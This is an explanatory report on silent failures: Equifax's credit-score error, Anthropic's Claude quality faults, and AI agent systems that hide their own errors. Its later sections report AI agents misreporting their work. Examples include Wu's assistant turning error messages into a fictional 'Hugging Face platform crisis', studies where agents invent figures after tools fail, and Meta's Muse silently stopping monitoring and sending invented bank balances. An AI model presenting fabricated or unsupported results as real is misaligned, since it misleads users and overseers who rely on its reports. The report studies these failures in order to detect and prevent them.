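It is uncertain how much harm the error did. Equifax said that only a small number of people may have received a different credit decision. The CFPB wrote that thousands may have been offered worse terms. In a press release, Pennsylvania described higher costs for tens of thousands, but it relied on Equifax's estimate that about 51,000 people in the state had lower scores, and a lower score does not always change the price of a loan.

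### Who found out, and when

Equifax discovered the error in March, according to the Pennsylvania settlement. If so, it kept selling some wrong scores for at least six more days before the partial fix.

Lenders first heard about the problem around May 20, according to an unnamed source in National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022). Equifax's chief executive told investors in June that the company had been working with customers for five or six weeks, so some may have heard slightly earlier. The silence period therefore lasted at most two weeks for Equifax and about nine weeks for a typical lender, including roughly six weeks after the repair.

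By then, lenders had made loans at the wrong prices and sold some of them. Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from lenders, announced the problem on June 1 in *Equifax Coding Error* (2022) and set out the corrections three weeks later in *Equifax Coding Issue* (2022). For loans that had gone through its own underwriting software, Fannie Mae would get the corrected scores from Equifax, send lenders a list and reprice the loans unless a lender objected within 45 days. For other loans, the lender had to obtain each corrected score itself. Lenders did not have to reconsider the original decisions. The corrections covered only existing loans, so they did not help applicants whom lenders had refused.

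Equifax did not tell the affected consumers directly. It did not answer when asked about this in June, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Credit Scores Glitch Still Being Analyzed* (2022). It later advised people who thought the error had affected them to contact their lender. In a letter, Senator Warren's office criticized the company for failing to alert consumers and cited a big bank where 18% of applicants had scores that were wrong by an average of 8 points.

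Equifax offered to reimburse lenders and insurers that corrected their prices, and dozens corrected them. It paid $470,000 in penalties to Pennsylvania and $725,000 to New York. The CFPB fined Equifax $15 million, according to the agency's *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*, but this penalty also covers how the company handled consumers' disputes about their records.

### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

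The main account of the Claude faults is Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). Language models like Claude write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. One fault sent requests to the wrong servers, and the other two interfered with the choice of tokens.

The routing fault began on August 5, when 0.8% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model went by mistake to servers that Anthropic was preparing for very long requests, of up to a million tokens. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the fault worse. In the worst hour, on August 31, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

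Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages usually went there too, so some users got a series of poor answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one misrouted message.

On August 25, Anthropic misconfigured one type of server. Three models then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong, such as Thai characters in an English answer or obvious syntax errors in code. The problem lasted until August 28 for two of the models and September 2 for the third, Sonnet 4.

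The remaining fault involved a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. To write the next token, Claude calculates a probability for each possible token, and the software discards the unlikely ones and picks at random from the rest. In December 2024, Anthropic found that the software sometimes dropped the most probable token, because parts of the calculation used different numerical precision and produced different results for which token that was. Engineers added a workaround, which they removed in late August 2025 when they fixed the precision problem. The removal exposed a deeper bug that, like Knight's Power Peg code, had done no harm until a later change. A fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results.

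Anthropic confirmed the compiler fault in one model, Claude Haiku 3.5, and suspected it in two others. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic did not publish the share of requests that either token fault affected.

*Model output quality* (2025), a notice on Anthropic's status page, said on September 12 that the company had identified the causes and applied fixes. The full explanation followed on September 17, which was 43 days after the routing fault began.

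### Meeting a rare fault in a test

Testing can detect a fault only if the fault affects at least one test request. If a fault affects a share *f* of all requests, a 95% chance of this takes ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *f*) independent test requests, by the same formula as for Starling's seeded tests. The table applies this formula to the routing fault, which also affected customers who used Claude through Amazon and Google.

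| Where and when | Share of requests misrouted | Test requests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Worst hour on August 31 | 16% | 18 |
| First weeks of August | 0.8% | 373 |
| Amazon Bedrock, at its peak | 0.18% | 1,663 |
| Google Cloud's Vertex AI | Less than 0.0004% | More than 700,000 |

At one cent each, 373 requests would cost less than $4. They would have to come from separate conversations, because messages in the same conversation tend to go to the same server.

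Encountering the fault was not enough to detect it, because a misrouted request still produced a readable answer. Anthropic relied on evaluations (sets of test tasks with scored answers), spot checks by engineers, and releasing new versions to a small group first. The evaluations did not show the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Their results were also noisy.

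An invented example shows how much the noise matters. Suppose Claude normally passes 80% of test tasks, but only 60% when requests are misrouted. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall pass rate falls to 79.84%. The standard error, the typical size of a chance variation, is 0.4/√*n* for *n* tasks, so it takes 250,000 tasks for this drop to reach twice the standard error. If 16% are misrouted, the pass rate falls to 76.8%, and 625 tasks are enough.

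Testing each group of servers separately would have required far fewer tasks. If engineers had sent ordinary requests straight to the long-request servers, every request would have been subject to the fault, and a drop from 80% to 60% would have shown up in a few dozen tasks. An even simpler check would have been to verify that short requests never go to servers meant for long ones. Engineers could have done this without judging the quality of the answers, but somebody would have had to think of the rule.

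Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its live systems. It also added a test for unexpected characters. Such a test takes few resources, but it has to allow for users who ask for text in another script, such as a translation into Thai.

### What user reports added

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. By late August the complaints were so frequent and persistent that Anthropic opened an investigation.

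Suppose one in 1,000 normal answers leads to a complaint, compared with one in 100 misrouted answers. If 0.8% of answers are misrouted, total complaints rise by only 7%, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation. If 16% are misrouted, total complaints more than double.

Complaints spiked on August 29, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them to that day's traffic change because the change seemed routine. Its privacy rules protected users by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, but this also made the faulty answers harder to find and reproduce. Examples that users submitted helped engineers separate the three faults.

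Complaints can also arise without any large fault. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) describes how OpenAI's Codex team investigated reports that Codex, its programming agent, had become worse. The team found a bug that could make answers switch languages mid-sentence, but it affected less than 0.25% of sessions. They also removed some older hardware that performed slightly worse. Neither problem explained a steady decline, and the team concluded that the reports had several smaller causes, including changes in how people used the product.

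### Another quality problem in 2026

The next spring, Anthropic had a similar problem in Claude Code's harness, the ordinary code that runs the AI model's tool calls and decides what the model sees. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces complaints about Claude Code's quality to three changes.

On March 4, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. On March 26, it released code that was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the code deleted it again at every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less of the reasoning behind its earlier choices. On April 16, Anthropic instructed the model to keep its messages short, which made it worse at programming.

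The deletion bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software tests. Staff also missed it in their own work, partly because two unrelated experiments hid it. After the fix, Anthropic had two Claude models review the faulty code. With access to all the relevant code, the newer model found the bug and the older one did not.

The instruction to write short messages had passed several weeks of testing. After users complained, Anthropic ran a wider set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for every such change and has more of its staff use the public version of the tool. It said users' reports had allowed it to find and fix the problems.

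LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers needed a warning during the incident, not an explanation weeks later. Its charge that Anthropic "silently degraded" the tool for seven weeks is only partly fair. Anthropic told users in the product when it made the March 4 change, but it did not tell them about the deletion bug, which it had not noticed.

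Customers notice an ordinary outage much sooner than wrong outputs. OpenAI (2026) reported that a faulty configuration disrupted several of its services on July 25, 2026, for two periods totaling about 85 minutes, and that users saw error messages. A customer's software can respond to an error by retrying or switching suppliers, but a poor answer doesn't trigger either response.

### What a drift monitor would have shown

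Lenders often monitor the scores they use for drift, a change over time in a model's inputs, outputs or accuracy. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). The lender divides the scores into bands and compares the share of applicants in each band with the share it expects from an earlier period:

PSI = Σ(*a* − *e*) · ln(*a*/*e*)

Here *e* is the expected share in a band, *a* is the actual share, and the sum covers all the bands. Both factors are positive if a band's share grows and negative if it shrinks, so every change adds to the total. The PSI is zero only if no share has changed. The usual alarm threshold of 0.1 is a rule of thumb.

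Suppose half of a lender's applicants normally score below a certain line and half above it. If the split changes to 60/40, the PSI is 0.1 × ln(0.6/0.5) − 0.1 × ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.04. The alarm goes off only when the split reaches about 66/34.

Equifax told lenders that about 12% of mortgage scores had changed. Most of those changed by 10 points or less, and fewer than 1% of all scores changed by more than 20. If one in eight of the changed scores had dropped below the line, the split would have become 51.5/48.5 and the PSI would have been 0.0009, less than a hundredth of the alarm level. Even if all of them had, the split would have been 62/38 and the PSI about 0.06.

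Using more bands can make the fault even harder to see. Suppose there are ten bands with 10% of applicants each, and 12% of the people in each band except the lowest drop to the next one down. Each middle band loses 1.2% of all applicants and gains the same number from the band above. Only the top and bottom bands change, to 8.8% and 11.2%, and the PSI is 0.003. If some people's scores rise while others' fall, the changes can cancel out completely. A fault can therefore lower a few people's scores by 25 points each and leave the PSI almost unchanged.

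A lender could set a lower alarm level but would get more false alarms. A shift from 50% to 51.5% reaches twice the standard error only with about 4,400 applications. While the lender collects them, the mix of applicants may change for ordinary reasons, such as a new advertising campaign.

Monitoring the attributes might have worked better than monitoring the scores. If the fixed date was a year too early, then starting on March 17, the oldest account of every applicant scored with that date would have looked a year younger than it was. If the date was only a few weeks off, the change would have been hard to notice.

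### Fixed test cases

A lender could also have sent Equifax the same test files every day, a form of the seeded test that Starling needed. With 12% of scores wrong, a set of 24 files would have had a 95% chance of including at least one wrong score. Equifax would have had to provide suitable files and score them on the live server.

The score for a fixed file should change slowly as its accounts grow older. With the fixed date, the score could have jumped on March 17 and then stayed the same. A tester who began on March 18 and expected a constant score would have concluded that the system worked.

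Fixed tests are harder to use with language models, because the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. Customers can still repeat tasks with checkable results, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests, but they would have to do so often enough to detect a rare fault.

### Comparing the old version with the new one

Record-level comparison means running the old and new versions of a system on the same records and comparing each pair of results. Equifax later analyzed its score shifts this way. If engineers had compared 1,000 files before the release, and 12% of the scores had changed, they would have seen about 120 differences. An error that barely affects the PSI is obvious in this comparison because rising scores do not cancel out falling ones.

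Comparing two versions requires computing time to run both and work to explain the differences. If a new version is supposed to change most scores, any mistakes are hidden among the intended changes. A lender usually cannot do this comparison itself because only the supplier has both versions.

Engineers can compare a language model's inputs even when its answers vary. Tibo and his colleagues compared the exact tokens that versions of their software from several months had sent to the model. They found two extra line breaks around the description of the available tools, and after further analysis they concluded that these had not affected performance. A test of the model's answers probably would not have revealed such a small difference.

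### Waiting for outcomes

If borrowers with wrongly lowered scores repay more often than those scores predict, the lender has evidence of an error without relying on Equifax. But repayment data takes months or years to collect, and there is none for applicants the lender refused. Outcome data is therefore better for detecting a gradual decline in a model's accuracy than a three-week fault.

AI companies can get some outcome data much sooner. The Codex team measured user retention every hour and trained models to find how it was linked to the hardware, software version and other features of users' requests. The results gave some support for the decision to remove the older hardware. People may leave for many other reasons, so the team also tested each type of hardware directly.

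### Replies that state what the supplier used

Equifax could have added a field to every score giving the date it used in its calculations. A lender's software could then have run a simple check and rejected any score whose date was not current. Including the date would have made the processing acknowledgment more informative than a score alone. Requiring tools to list the settings they applied would similarly help when they silently ignore part of a request.

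The date has to come from the calculation itself. If another part of the software had added the current date to each reply, the lender would have received a false assurance.

### Notice of changes and faults

A contract can require a supplier to tell customers before changing a system. Such a clause would probably not have helped with Anthropic's traffic change of August 29, which nobody expected to affect answers. An AI company that announced every such change would send so many notices that customers would soon stop reading them. It makes more sense to require notice only of changes meant to alter outputs, such as a new model version.

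A duty to report faults would have made a greater difference at Equifax. If Equifax discovered the error by March 31, a two-day reporting deadline would have meant that lenders knew by April 2 instead of in late May. They could have delayed decisions for a few days or used another bureau's scores. They could also have corrected some loans before the borrowers signed.

The notice has to include enough detail for customers to act on it. In *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, someone replied that a recent fix had addressed the problem, and a user asked when the fix was made. Without the dates, a customer doesn't know which past answers to check. Fannie Mae's lists were much more useful because they included the affected loans and their corrected scores.

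A supplier may want to wait until it understands a fault, since an early warning can turn out to be wrong and cost it business. It can instead send a short notice and add details later. On October 27, 2026, OpenAI announced a "potential issue" in *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) while still checking how the issue affected users. Customers who read such a notice know to be careful, but not whether the answers are wrong or only slow.

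A supplier cannot warn its customers about a fault until it knows of the fault, so customers also need an effective way to report problems. New York's settlement with Equifax requires the company to monitor customers' error reports at least once a week, according to Hudson Valley Press' *AG Letitia James Secures $725,000 From Equifax*.

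## An AI agent system that turned its own errors into plausible reports

People who can read all of a system's code and logs may still miss its failures. In spring 2026, the independent researcher Wei Wu recorded 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a personal assistant built from AI agents. In four of them, the assistant sent its user plausible messages with false content. For one of these messages, a model had used the system's own error messages to write an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis".

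An agent works through a task in many steps. The harness sends the language model a text containing the task and a list of tools, such as a database, a web search or a program that sends messages. The model responds with a request, for example to read a certain file. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends everything back. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. The text is the model's only source of information about what the tools did, so if an error message ends up where the data should be, only its wording shows that the tool failed.

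*When Errors Become Narratives* describes Wu's AI assistant, which has run on a single Mac since March 2026. It uses OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, to exchange messages with its user over WhatsApp and Discord. About 40 scheduled jobs collect material and write digests, using models from eight providers. Wu protects the system with 4,286 unit tests of individual pieces of code and a daily audit of 827 checks.

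Wu counted an incident only if it had reached the live system and gone unnoticed for a time while every automated indicator looked normal. The sample therefore excludes failures that the tests caught and any failure still hidden when the study ended. All 22 cases come from one system with one human operator. Anthropic's Claude helped Wu build the assistant, write the incident reports and classify the failures, and it drafted the paper under Wu's supervision. No independent reviewer checked the classification, although the incident reports and code are public.

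### Five ways an error stayed hidden

Wu classified the incidents by how the error escaped notice, because the same kind of mistake kept appearing in unrelated jobs.

| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the computer or operating system | 1, plus 6 smaller events | A monitoring program crashed on a malformed character and stayed off for seven days |
| Wrong assumptions in the design | 4 | A program looked for a file in three places, all wrong, and ran without its filter for five days |
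| Swallowed or diluted errors | 5 | A digest failed two days in a row, and the alert did not give the cause |
| Fabrication | 4 | A model wrote an analysis based on error messages |
| Skipped steps and blocked diagnostic tools | 8 | A finished, tested job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

The failed digest is an example of dilution. Other jobs had used up a provider's free quota, and the provider stated this in its reply. One program wrapped the reply in a general "Bad Gateway" error, the next did not read the details, and the last kept only the error code and a short phrase. The alert reached a person, who could not tell from it what to fix.

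### From a malformed character to a platform crisis

A nightly job called "dream" looks for connections among about 290 notes. In the first round, a model extracts the notes' main points, and the job stores them in a temporary cache. In the second round, a model reads the cached points and writes an analysis.

The fabricated crisis began with text that the system had copied from a website. Some characters, including most emoji, can be stored as a pair of codes, and this text contained half of a pair, which has no meaning by itself. When the program writing the request to the model reached this half, it stopped with an error and left the request incomplete. The system sent it anyway.

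The adapter, the program that passes requests to the AI providers, rejected the incomplete request with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON". The request was no longer valid JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data.

A logging function then printed the error message to the output channel the job used for its results. The job treated everything on that channel as points from the notes, so it filled the cache with error messages.

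In the second round, the job asked a model to find themes in the cache. The model produced a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the assistant sent it to the user as a routine digest. Wu suggests that trouble at a platform was the most probable story to fit a set of error codes.

### Which stage could have refused the input

The program that wrote the request could have replaced the malformed character or canceled the request. The adapter rejected it, and its reply was a correct processing acknowledgment. But the job stored this rejection as if it were a result.

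The best place to stop the error was therefore where the job saved the reply. The job could have checked that the request had succeeded and that the reply was formatted as a list of points. An error message would have failed both checks. By the second round, the model would have had to recognize the error from its wording alone.

Wu's most important repair was to add three characters, `>&2`, to the logging function. On a Mac, a program has one output channel for results and another for diagnostic messages, and the job captured only the first. The added characters send the log message to the second channel, so it no longer reaches the cache and the second model cannot base a story on it.

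This repair does not recover the failed request, so its notes would still be missing from the analysis. If every request failed, the second model would receive an empty cache and might still invent something, as other models did when Asadi and colleagues asked them about images without sending any. Wu also made the system clean up malformed characters and added instructions to the prompt not to use error text as material. A simple check of inputs against outputs would help too. If 290 notes go in and no usable points come out, the job should not send a digest.

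### Three other fabrications

In another incident, a monitoring program's alert looked like an ordinary message in the chat history. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model told them to change a security setting on the Mac. In a third incident, a model received a list of the day's research papers as background and announced a software release that had never happened. The papers were real, but the prompt did not explain where they came from or why they were included.

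The remaining case shows that ordinary code can fabricate a report too. When a model failed to write a weekly review, a script filled the report with leftover headings and recorded that a model had written it. For weeks, the result looked normal at a glance.

Wu now keeps alerts out of the chat history and labels the source of any material the system adds to a prompt. The prompts also forbid certain phrases from past fabrications. Wu treats these instructions as the last line of defense because they work only if the model follows them.

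### How often models invent an answer when a tool fails

Two experiments tested how models respond to failed tools. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked a model for facts it could get only from a tool, such as the balance of a fictional bank account. The tool never returned a usable answer. The team counted a reply as dishonest if the model presented an unsupported value as real or gave a false reason for declining to answer.

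When the tool's reply had the status "error", Gemini 2.5 Flash gave no dishonest replies under the team's standard prompt. When the status was "ok" but the data was unusable, between 3.5% and 45.3% of its replies were dishonest, depending on what was wrong with the data. The rate was highest when "REDACTED" replaced the value. Across all types of failure, 14.1% of replies were dishonest. Adding a sentence that required the model to state whether the retrieval had succeeded before it answered reduced this to 0.87%.

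Wu's cache contained the text of an error message without an error status. Sethi and colleagues did not test this combination, but their results still suggest that a program should pass on a reply's status along with its content.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on tasks with real files and databases and deliberately made some of the tools fail. In 2,100 such runs, the agents asserted a wrong or unsupported answer 17.3% of the time, ranging from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. They fabricated an answer in 38.3% of runs when a tool returned plausible but incomplete or altered data, but in only 15.3% when the operating system denied access to a file. In 78.1% of the runs with denied access, they gave no answer or reported that the data was unavailable.

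In one run, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750. The team built a monitor that compares figures in the answer with the tools' outputs and sends doubtful answers back for revision without blocking them. With the monitor, the share of fabricated answers fell to 10.8%. But the monitor cannot catch the revenue error, because $32,000 is the correct total of the rows the agent received. To expose that error, the database would have to return the full table's row count, just as Starling's screening system could have reported how many names it had compared.

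### How long the failures lasted and who noticed them

*When Errors Become Narratives* reports silence periods of 13 hours to 60 days, although it also describes a nine-hour outage. During that outage, a filter held back alerts because of quiet hours, a second program logged a warning without sending it, and a restart script reported success without checking that the system worked.

The 13-hour failure began when an agent saved notes about a finished task in HEARTBEAT.md, a file name that the OpenClaw framework reserves. If the file contains any text, OpenClaw instructs the model to reply with a short code whenever nothing needs attention, and another program removes the code before the reply goes out. The model answered every message from the user with this code, so the user received nothing. Each component worked as its designers intended. The system now prevents agents from writing to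 such files.

In the 60-day failure, backups to an external disk did not work because macOS had denied the scheduled backup program access. Wu tested and rejected six other explanations. macOS had also denied access to some of the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that the system recorded as normal. These results were as ambiguous as the missing alerts at Starling, so the tools now report a denial of access separately.

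The assistant had been running for only about three months when the study ended, so no failure could have lasted much longer than that. A study of an older system might find failures that lasted longer.

A person reading the assistant's output noticed about 70% of the failures, for instance when a digest seemed shallow or did not arrive. The tests found almost none, but that result follows from how Wu chose the cases. The 70% figure is rough because Wu does not publish the count behind it and concedes that the operator may have been unusually attentive.

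Wu now spends 30 minutes a week reading the output as a user would, without working on the code. This only helps if the reader knows enough to doubt a message. Someone who did not follow AI news might have believed that Hugging Face was in trouble. Wu also has a model criticize the previous day's messages. The model has found a real fabrication, but it has also wrongly reported that a message had been shortened.

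### What the audit could have caught

Partway through the study, Wu checked whether the daily audit, as it stood before each of the first 15 incidents, could have caught that incident. It could not have caught any of them, although it could have given a partial warning of two. This result is weak evidence of how useful the audit was overall, because an incident it caught in time would not have been silent and so would not be in the sample.

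In 12 of the 15 cases, the audit missed the problem because it had no check for that kind of problem, so running the existing checks more often would not have helped. After Wu added new checks, the audit could at least partly block 13 of the 15 from recurring. That figure is the developers' own assessment of their checks, not a count of repeated failures that the checks stopped.

Wu concludes that audits are good at preventing old failures from returning but poor at predicting new ones. An old failure can still return if the repair covers only one place. Two days after Wu added a missing line to one script, an automated tool left the same line out of eight others. Wu then began writing programs that search the entire codebase for each known type of mistake. None of the mistakes these programs cover had recurred by the end of the study, but some of the programs were only weeks old.

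### The 67 checks that ran empty code

At least 67 of the audit's checks had tested nothing for months. Each check was stored as a record with a labeled field for the code to run, but in these 67 records the code was in a field with a different label. The audit program ran the contents of the usual field, which was empty. This produced no errors, so the audit recorded 67 passes.

Another fault in the audit made its reports look better than they should have. A check could end in a pass, a failure or an error, but the summary counted only the failures. If a check crashed before testing anything, the summary still listed all the invariants as holding.

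Wu discovered the 67 empty checks by deliberately breaking a rule that a new check was supposed to enforce. The check passed anyway, which led Wu to the mislabeled field. In this method, which Wu calls sabotage validation, a developer tests a check by introducing the fault it is meant to detect, confirming that the check fails, and then removing the fault.

The method also exposed checks that searched the code for a phrase and always found it, because the phrase appeared in the check's own code. Deleting the phrase from the rest of the code reveals this problem, which someone reading the check might miss.

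At ten minutes per check, testing all 827 by sabotage would take almost 140 hours. If 67 of them are empty, testing a random sample of about 35 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one, and takes about six hours. An even quicker solution for this particular fault is to make the audit program reject any check that has no code.

If the check catches a deliberately introduced fault, that proves only that it could detect that fault on that day. A later change to the audit program could disable the check again, so someone has to repeat the test. The developer also has to run the test on a copy of the system or reliably remove the fault afterward, because a fault left in place may cause the failure the test was meant to prevent.

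### Omissions that passed from planner to reviewer

The fabrications Wu described began with text that should not have been in a prompt. A pipeline of agents can also fail because an early stage leaves something out, so later stages have nothing to reject. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, studied this in programs that use AI agents to write secure code or repair security flaws. They ran seven such programs on 150 tasks and got 1,030 usable traces (records of what the agents did at each step). In 170 of these traces, the finished code passed the available tests but still had a security flaw.

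These silent failures are of a narrower kind than Wu's, and the evidence for them is stronger in one respect, because a second researcher independently classified 35 of the cases and agreed with the first far more often than chance would predict. But the team chose many of the tasks to find more examples of particular patterns, so 170 out of 1,030 does not measure how often such failures occur in general.

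In 82 of the 170 cases, the agents left out a necessary protection. Often they renamed variables or added a length check but kept the dangerous command. In 52 cases they introduced a new flaw, and in 36 they added a protection that an attacker could bypass.

Four of the seven programs divide the work among several agents, and these programs produced 115 of the failures. A planner or architect designs the repair, an engineer writes the code, and in most cases a reviewer checks it. In 31 cases, the planner left out a security requirement, the engineer followed the incomplete plan, and the reviewer did not object. In another 29, the gap began in the architect's design. In 27 more, the design added a new weakness, often in configuration files that the task had not asked for. A reviewer took part in all three patterns, which account for 87 of the 115 failures.

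One task involved a program that opens files for its users. The planner divided the work into reading the file and formatting the reply, but left out the requirement to keep users inside one safe folder. The engineer's code joined the user's text to the folder's address, so a user could type a path that led to other files on the computer. The reviewer checked whether the program did what the plan described and approved it. This approval was a processing acknowledgment, but it didn't establish that the program was safe.

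The 87 cases do not show how often reviewers miss security flaws. If a reviewer caught a flaw and the engineer repaired it, the finished code was safe and the case did not enter the sample. GPT-4o-mini played every role, so the planner and the reviewer may have overlooked the same flaws. In 26 of the tasks, at least three of the seven programs left the same type of flaw in the code. Bai and colleagues caution that the prompts and tasks, as well as the model, could explain this. GPT-4o-mini is an inexpensive model from 2024, and newer models may make fewer of these mistakes.

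The planner could attach a list of security requirements to its plan, and each later agent could confirm that it had met them. This would not help if the planner left a requirement off the list. A separate test that tries to open a file outside the safe folder would expose the flaw even if the agents had confirmed every requirement on the list. The team's automated security checks flagged 252 pieces of code that had passed the ordinary tests. A researcher then rejected 82 of these warnings as false alarms, so about one in three wasted a reviewer's time.

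### A monitoring task that stopped without notice

An agent can also stop working without sending a message. *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails*, a September 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes a Meta employee's test of the company's new agent, Muse. The employee asked Muse to watch for tickets and other items that sell out quickly, but it stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes. It also silently ignored other errors and sometimes turned off the monitoring "for no apparent reason". Meta modeled Muse on OpenClaw, the framework that Wu's assistant uses.

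This account comes from a single internal post that Reuters saw. Meta did not respond to Reuters' questions about the incident, and the post does not explain why the monitoring stopped.

For someone waiting for tickets, silence normally means that none are available, so the user has no reason to suspect a failure. Meta has a second agent that monitors the actions Muse plans to take and sometimes makes it ask for permission, according to Republic World's *Meta Launches New AI Agent That Can Access Other Apps*. But because this agent reviews planned actions, it is unlikely to detect that Muse has stopped acting.

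A heartbeat would fit this task well. The tool that loads the ticket page could record the time of each load, and a separate program could alert the user if five minutes passed without a new record. The record has to come from the page load itself, because status messages from Muse could continue after the loading had stopped, like the misleading heartbeats in Azure. The user would get some false alarms when the ticket site was slow, and a five-minute limit would still be too long for tickets that sell out in two minutes.

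Muse also sent some employees messages they had not asked for. In November, The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent* reported that an employee who used Muse to check fishing weather and tides had received the balances of two bank accounts. He had never discussed banking with Muse and feared the figures belonged to someone else. Meta said many of the messages employees had reported were hallucinations that it had since fixed.

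A member of the Meta team linked the invented messages to instructions that pushed Muse to write to users between sessions, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta alertaron que Muse, el agente de IA, accedió a* (2026). If that is right, Muse had to produce a message even when it had nothing to report. The employee could not tell from the message whether Muse had invented the balances or leaked another customer's data. If Muse were required to attach the record behind each figure, the harness could hold back any balance with no record or with a record from a different account.

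## An experiment with AI agents: warnings against withheld results

When a tool's result looks wrong, a harness can pass it to the model with a warning or hold it back. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) compared the two in tests where a data service gave wrong counts. Without protection, agents built on seven AI models reported a wrong number in 74.0% of these tests. A warning reduced this only to 70.1%. Withholding the number reduced it to 1.7%, mostly because the agents then gave no number.

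Researchers from Virginia Tech and the biotechnology company Genentech released the preprint in November. No other team appears to have published a replication yet.

### A filter that the service ignores

An API is an interface through which one program requests data from another. Suppose an agent uses an API to ask a catalog of tissue samples how many are human and contain a tumor, but its instructions give the wrong name for the tumor filter. Many services ignore a filter they don't recognize. If the catalog does this, it counts all the human samples and returns the total with HTTP 200, the success code, and nothing in the reply shows that it ignored the tumor filter.

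Dip and colleagues tested 15 public research services with plausible mistakes. Ten ignored at least one misnamed filter. In the worst case, the chemistry database ChEMBL returned a count of 2,921,148, about 691 times the correct count of 4,225. Three services ignored a filter whose value contained a typo, and six of the 14 tested for page size sent fewer records than requested without reporting an error. Eleven of the 15 failed silently in at least one of these ways. The team chose the mistakes, so the results don't measure how often agents make them.

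Commercial services have the same problem. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent deliberately faulty requests to services from 27 vendors. When the vendor had published the rule in a form that software could check, all 111 faulty requests produced an error, but when the rule was only in a sentence written for human readers, 44 of 61 failed silently. One people-search service found 28,417 people for the job level "vp" and none for "vice_president".

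In 94 of the team's agent runs, the service returned an empty result because it could not interpret the request. The agents tried another value in only 11 of those runs and never found the right one. In 41% of the runs they told the user that no such records existed, and in 12% they invented a figure. On one filter, agents chose an invalid value in all 88 attempts before the researchers added a machine-readable list of valid values, and in none of the 89 attempts afterward. The researchers have ties to Monid, the company whose platform they used to reach the vendors.

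### Checking a count by splitting it

SilentGuard, the program that Dip and colleagues built, tests a count by sending the same service two more queries. If the service returns a count of 240 human samples, its counts of human samples with and without a tumor must add up to 240. The program can check this invariant without having the correct counts.

The table shows an invented catalog of 400 samples.

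| Query | Working service | Tumor filter ignored | Human filter ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, with tumor | 90 | 240 | 130 |
| Human, without tumor | 150 | 240 | 270 |
| Sum of these two | 240 | 480 | 400 |
| Human | 240 | 240 | 400 |

If the service ignores the tumor filter, both halves return 240 and the sum is 480, so the check catches the error. But if it ignores the human filter, the sums match even though the answer of 130 is wrong. The harness therefore has to split the count by the human filter too. "Human, with tumor" and "not human, with tumor" then both return 130, which adds up to 260, but the service reports only 130 samples with a tumor.

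In general, for a request with conditions *C*₁ to *C*ₖ, the harness tests each condition *C*ᵢ in turn:

*N*(all conditions) + *N*(the other conditions, and not *C*ᵢ) = *N*(the other conditions)

Here *N* is the count that the service returns. Each condition needs two extra queries, so a request with three conditions needs six.

The check misses any error that keeps the sums consistent. If a search for "tumor" also finds samples labeled "tumor-adjacent", the count is too high but the two halves still add up. A service that gave false but consistent answers to every query would pass too.

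The check can also fail when the service is working. If ten of the 240 human samples have nothing in the tumor field, the two halves may add up to only 230. A third query for blank fields would solve this, but SilentGuard doesn't make one. Totals that change between queries cause the same problem. The equation held for all 25 queries the team tried on live services, but that is a small sample.

### The experiment

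The agents had to answer 36 questions about a catalog of 400 invented records, such as how many records met two or three conditions. The catalog returned only a number, so the agents could not inspect the records. The team programmed six faults into the catalog. In one, it joined conditions with "or" instead of "and", and in another it never reported more than five records. Each fault affected every request, so asking again did not help. The agents ran on seven open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered every question twice under each fault and twice without a fault.

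When a count failed the check, SilentGuard repeated the request once. If it failed again, the harness removed the number and told the agent to ask in a different way or answer that the count could not be determined. The harness accepted only a count that had passed, and after rejecting two other numbers from the agent, it gave the answer "cannot be determined". The accepted count also had to come from a query with at least as many conditions as any other in that run, to stop the agent from answering an easier question.

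| Method | Wrong, with a fault | Correct, with a fault | No count given, with a fault | Correct, without a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% | 84.9% |
| Warning | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% | 86.3% |
| Warning and permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% |
| SilentGuard withholds the count | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% | 84.9% |

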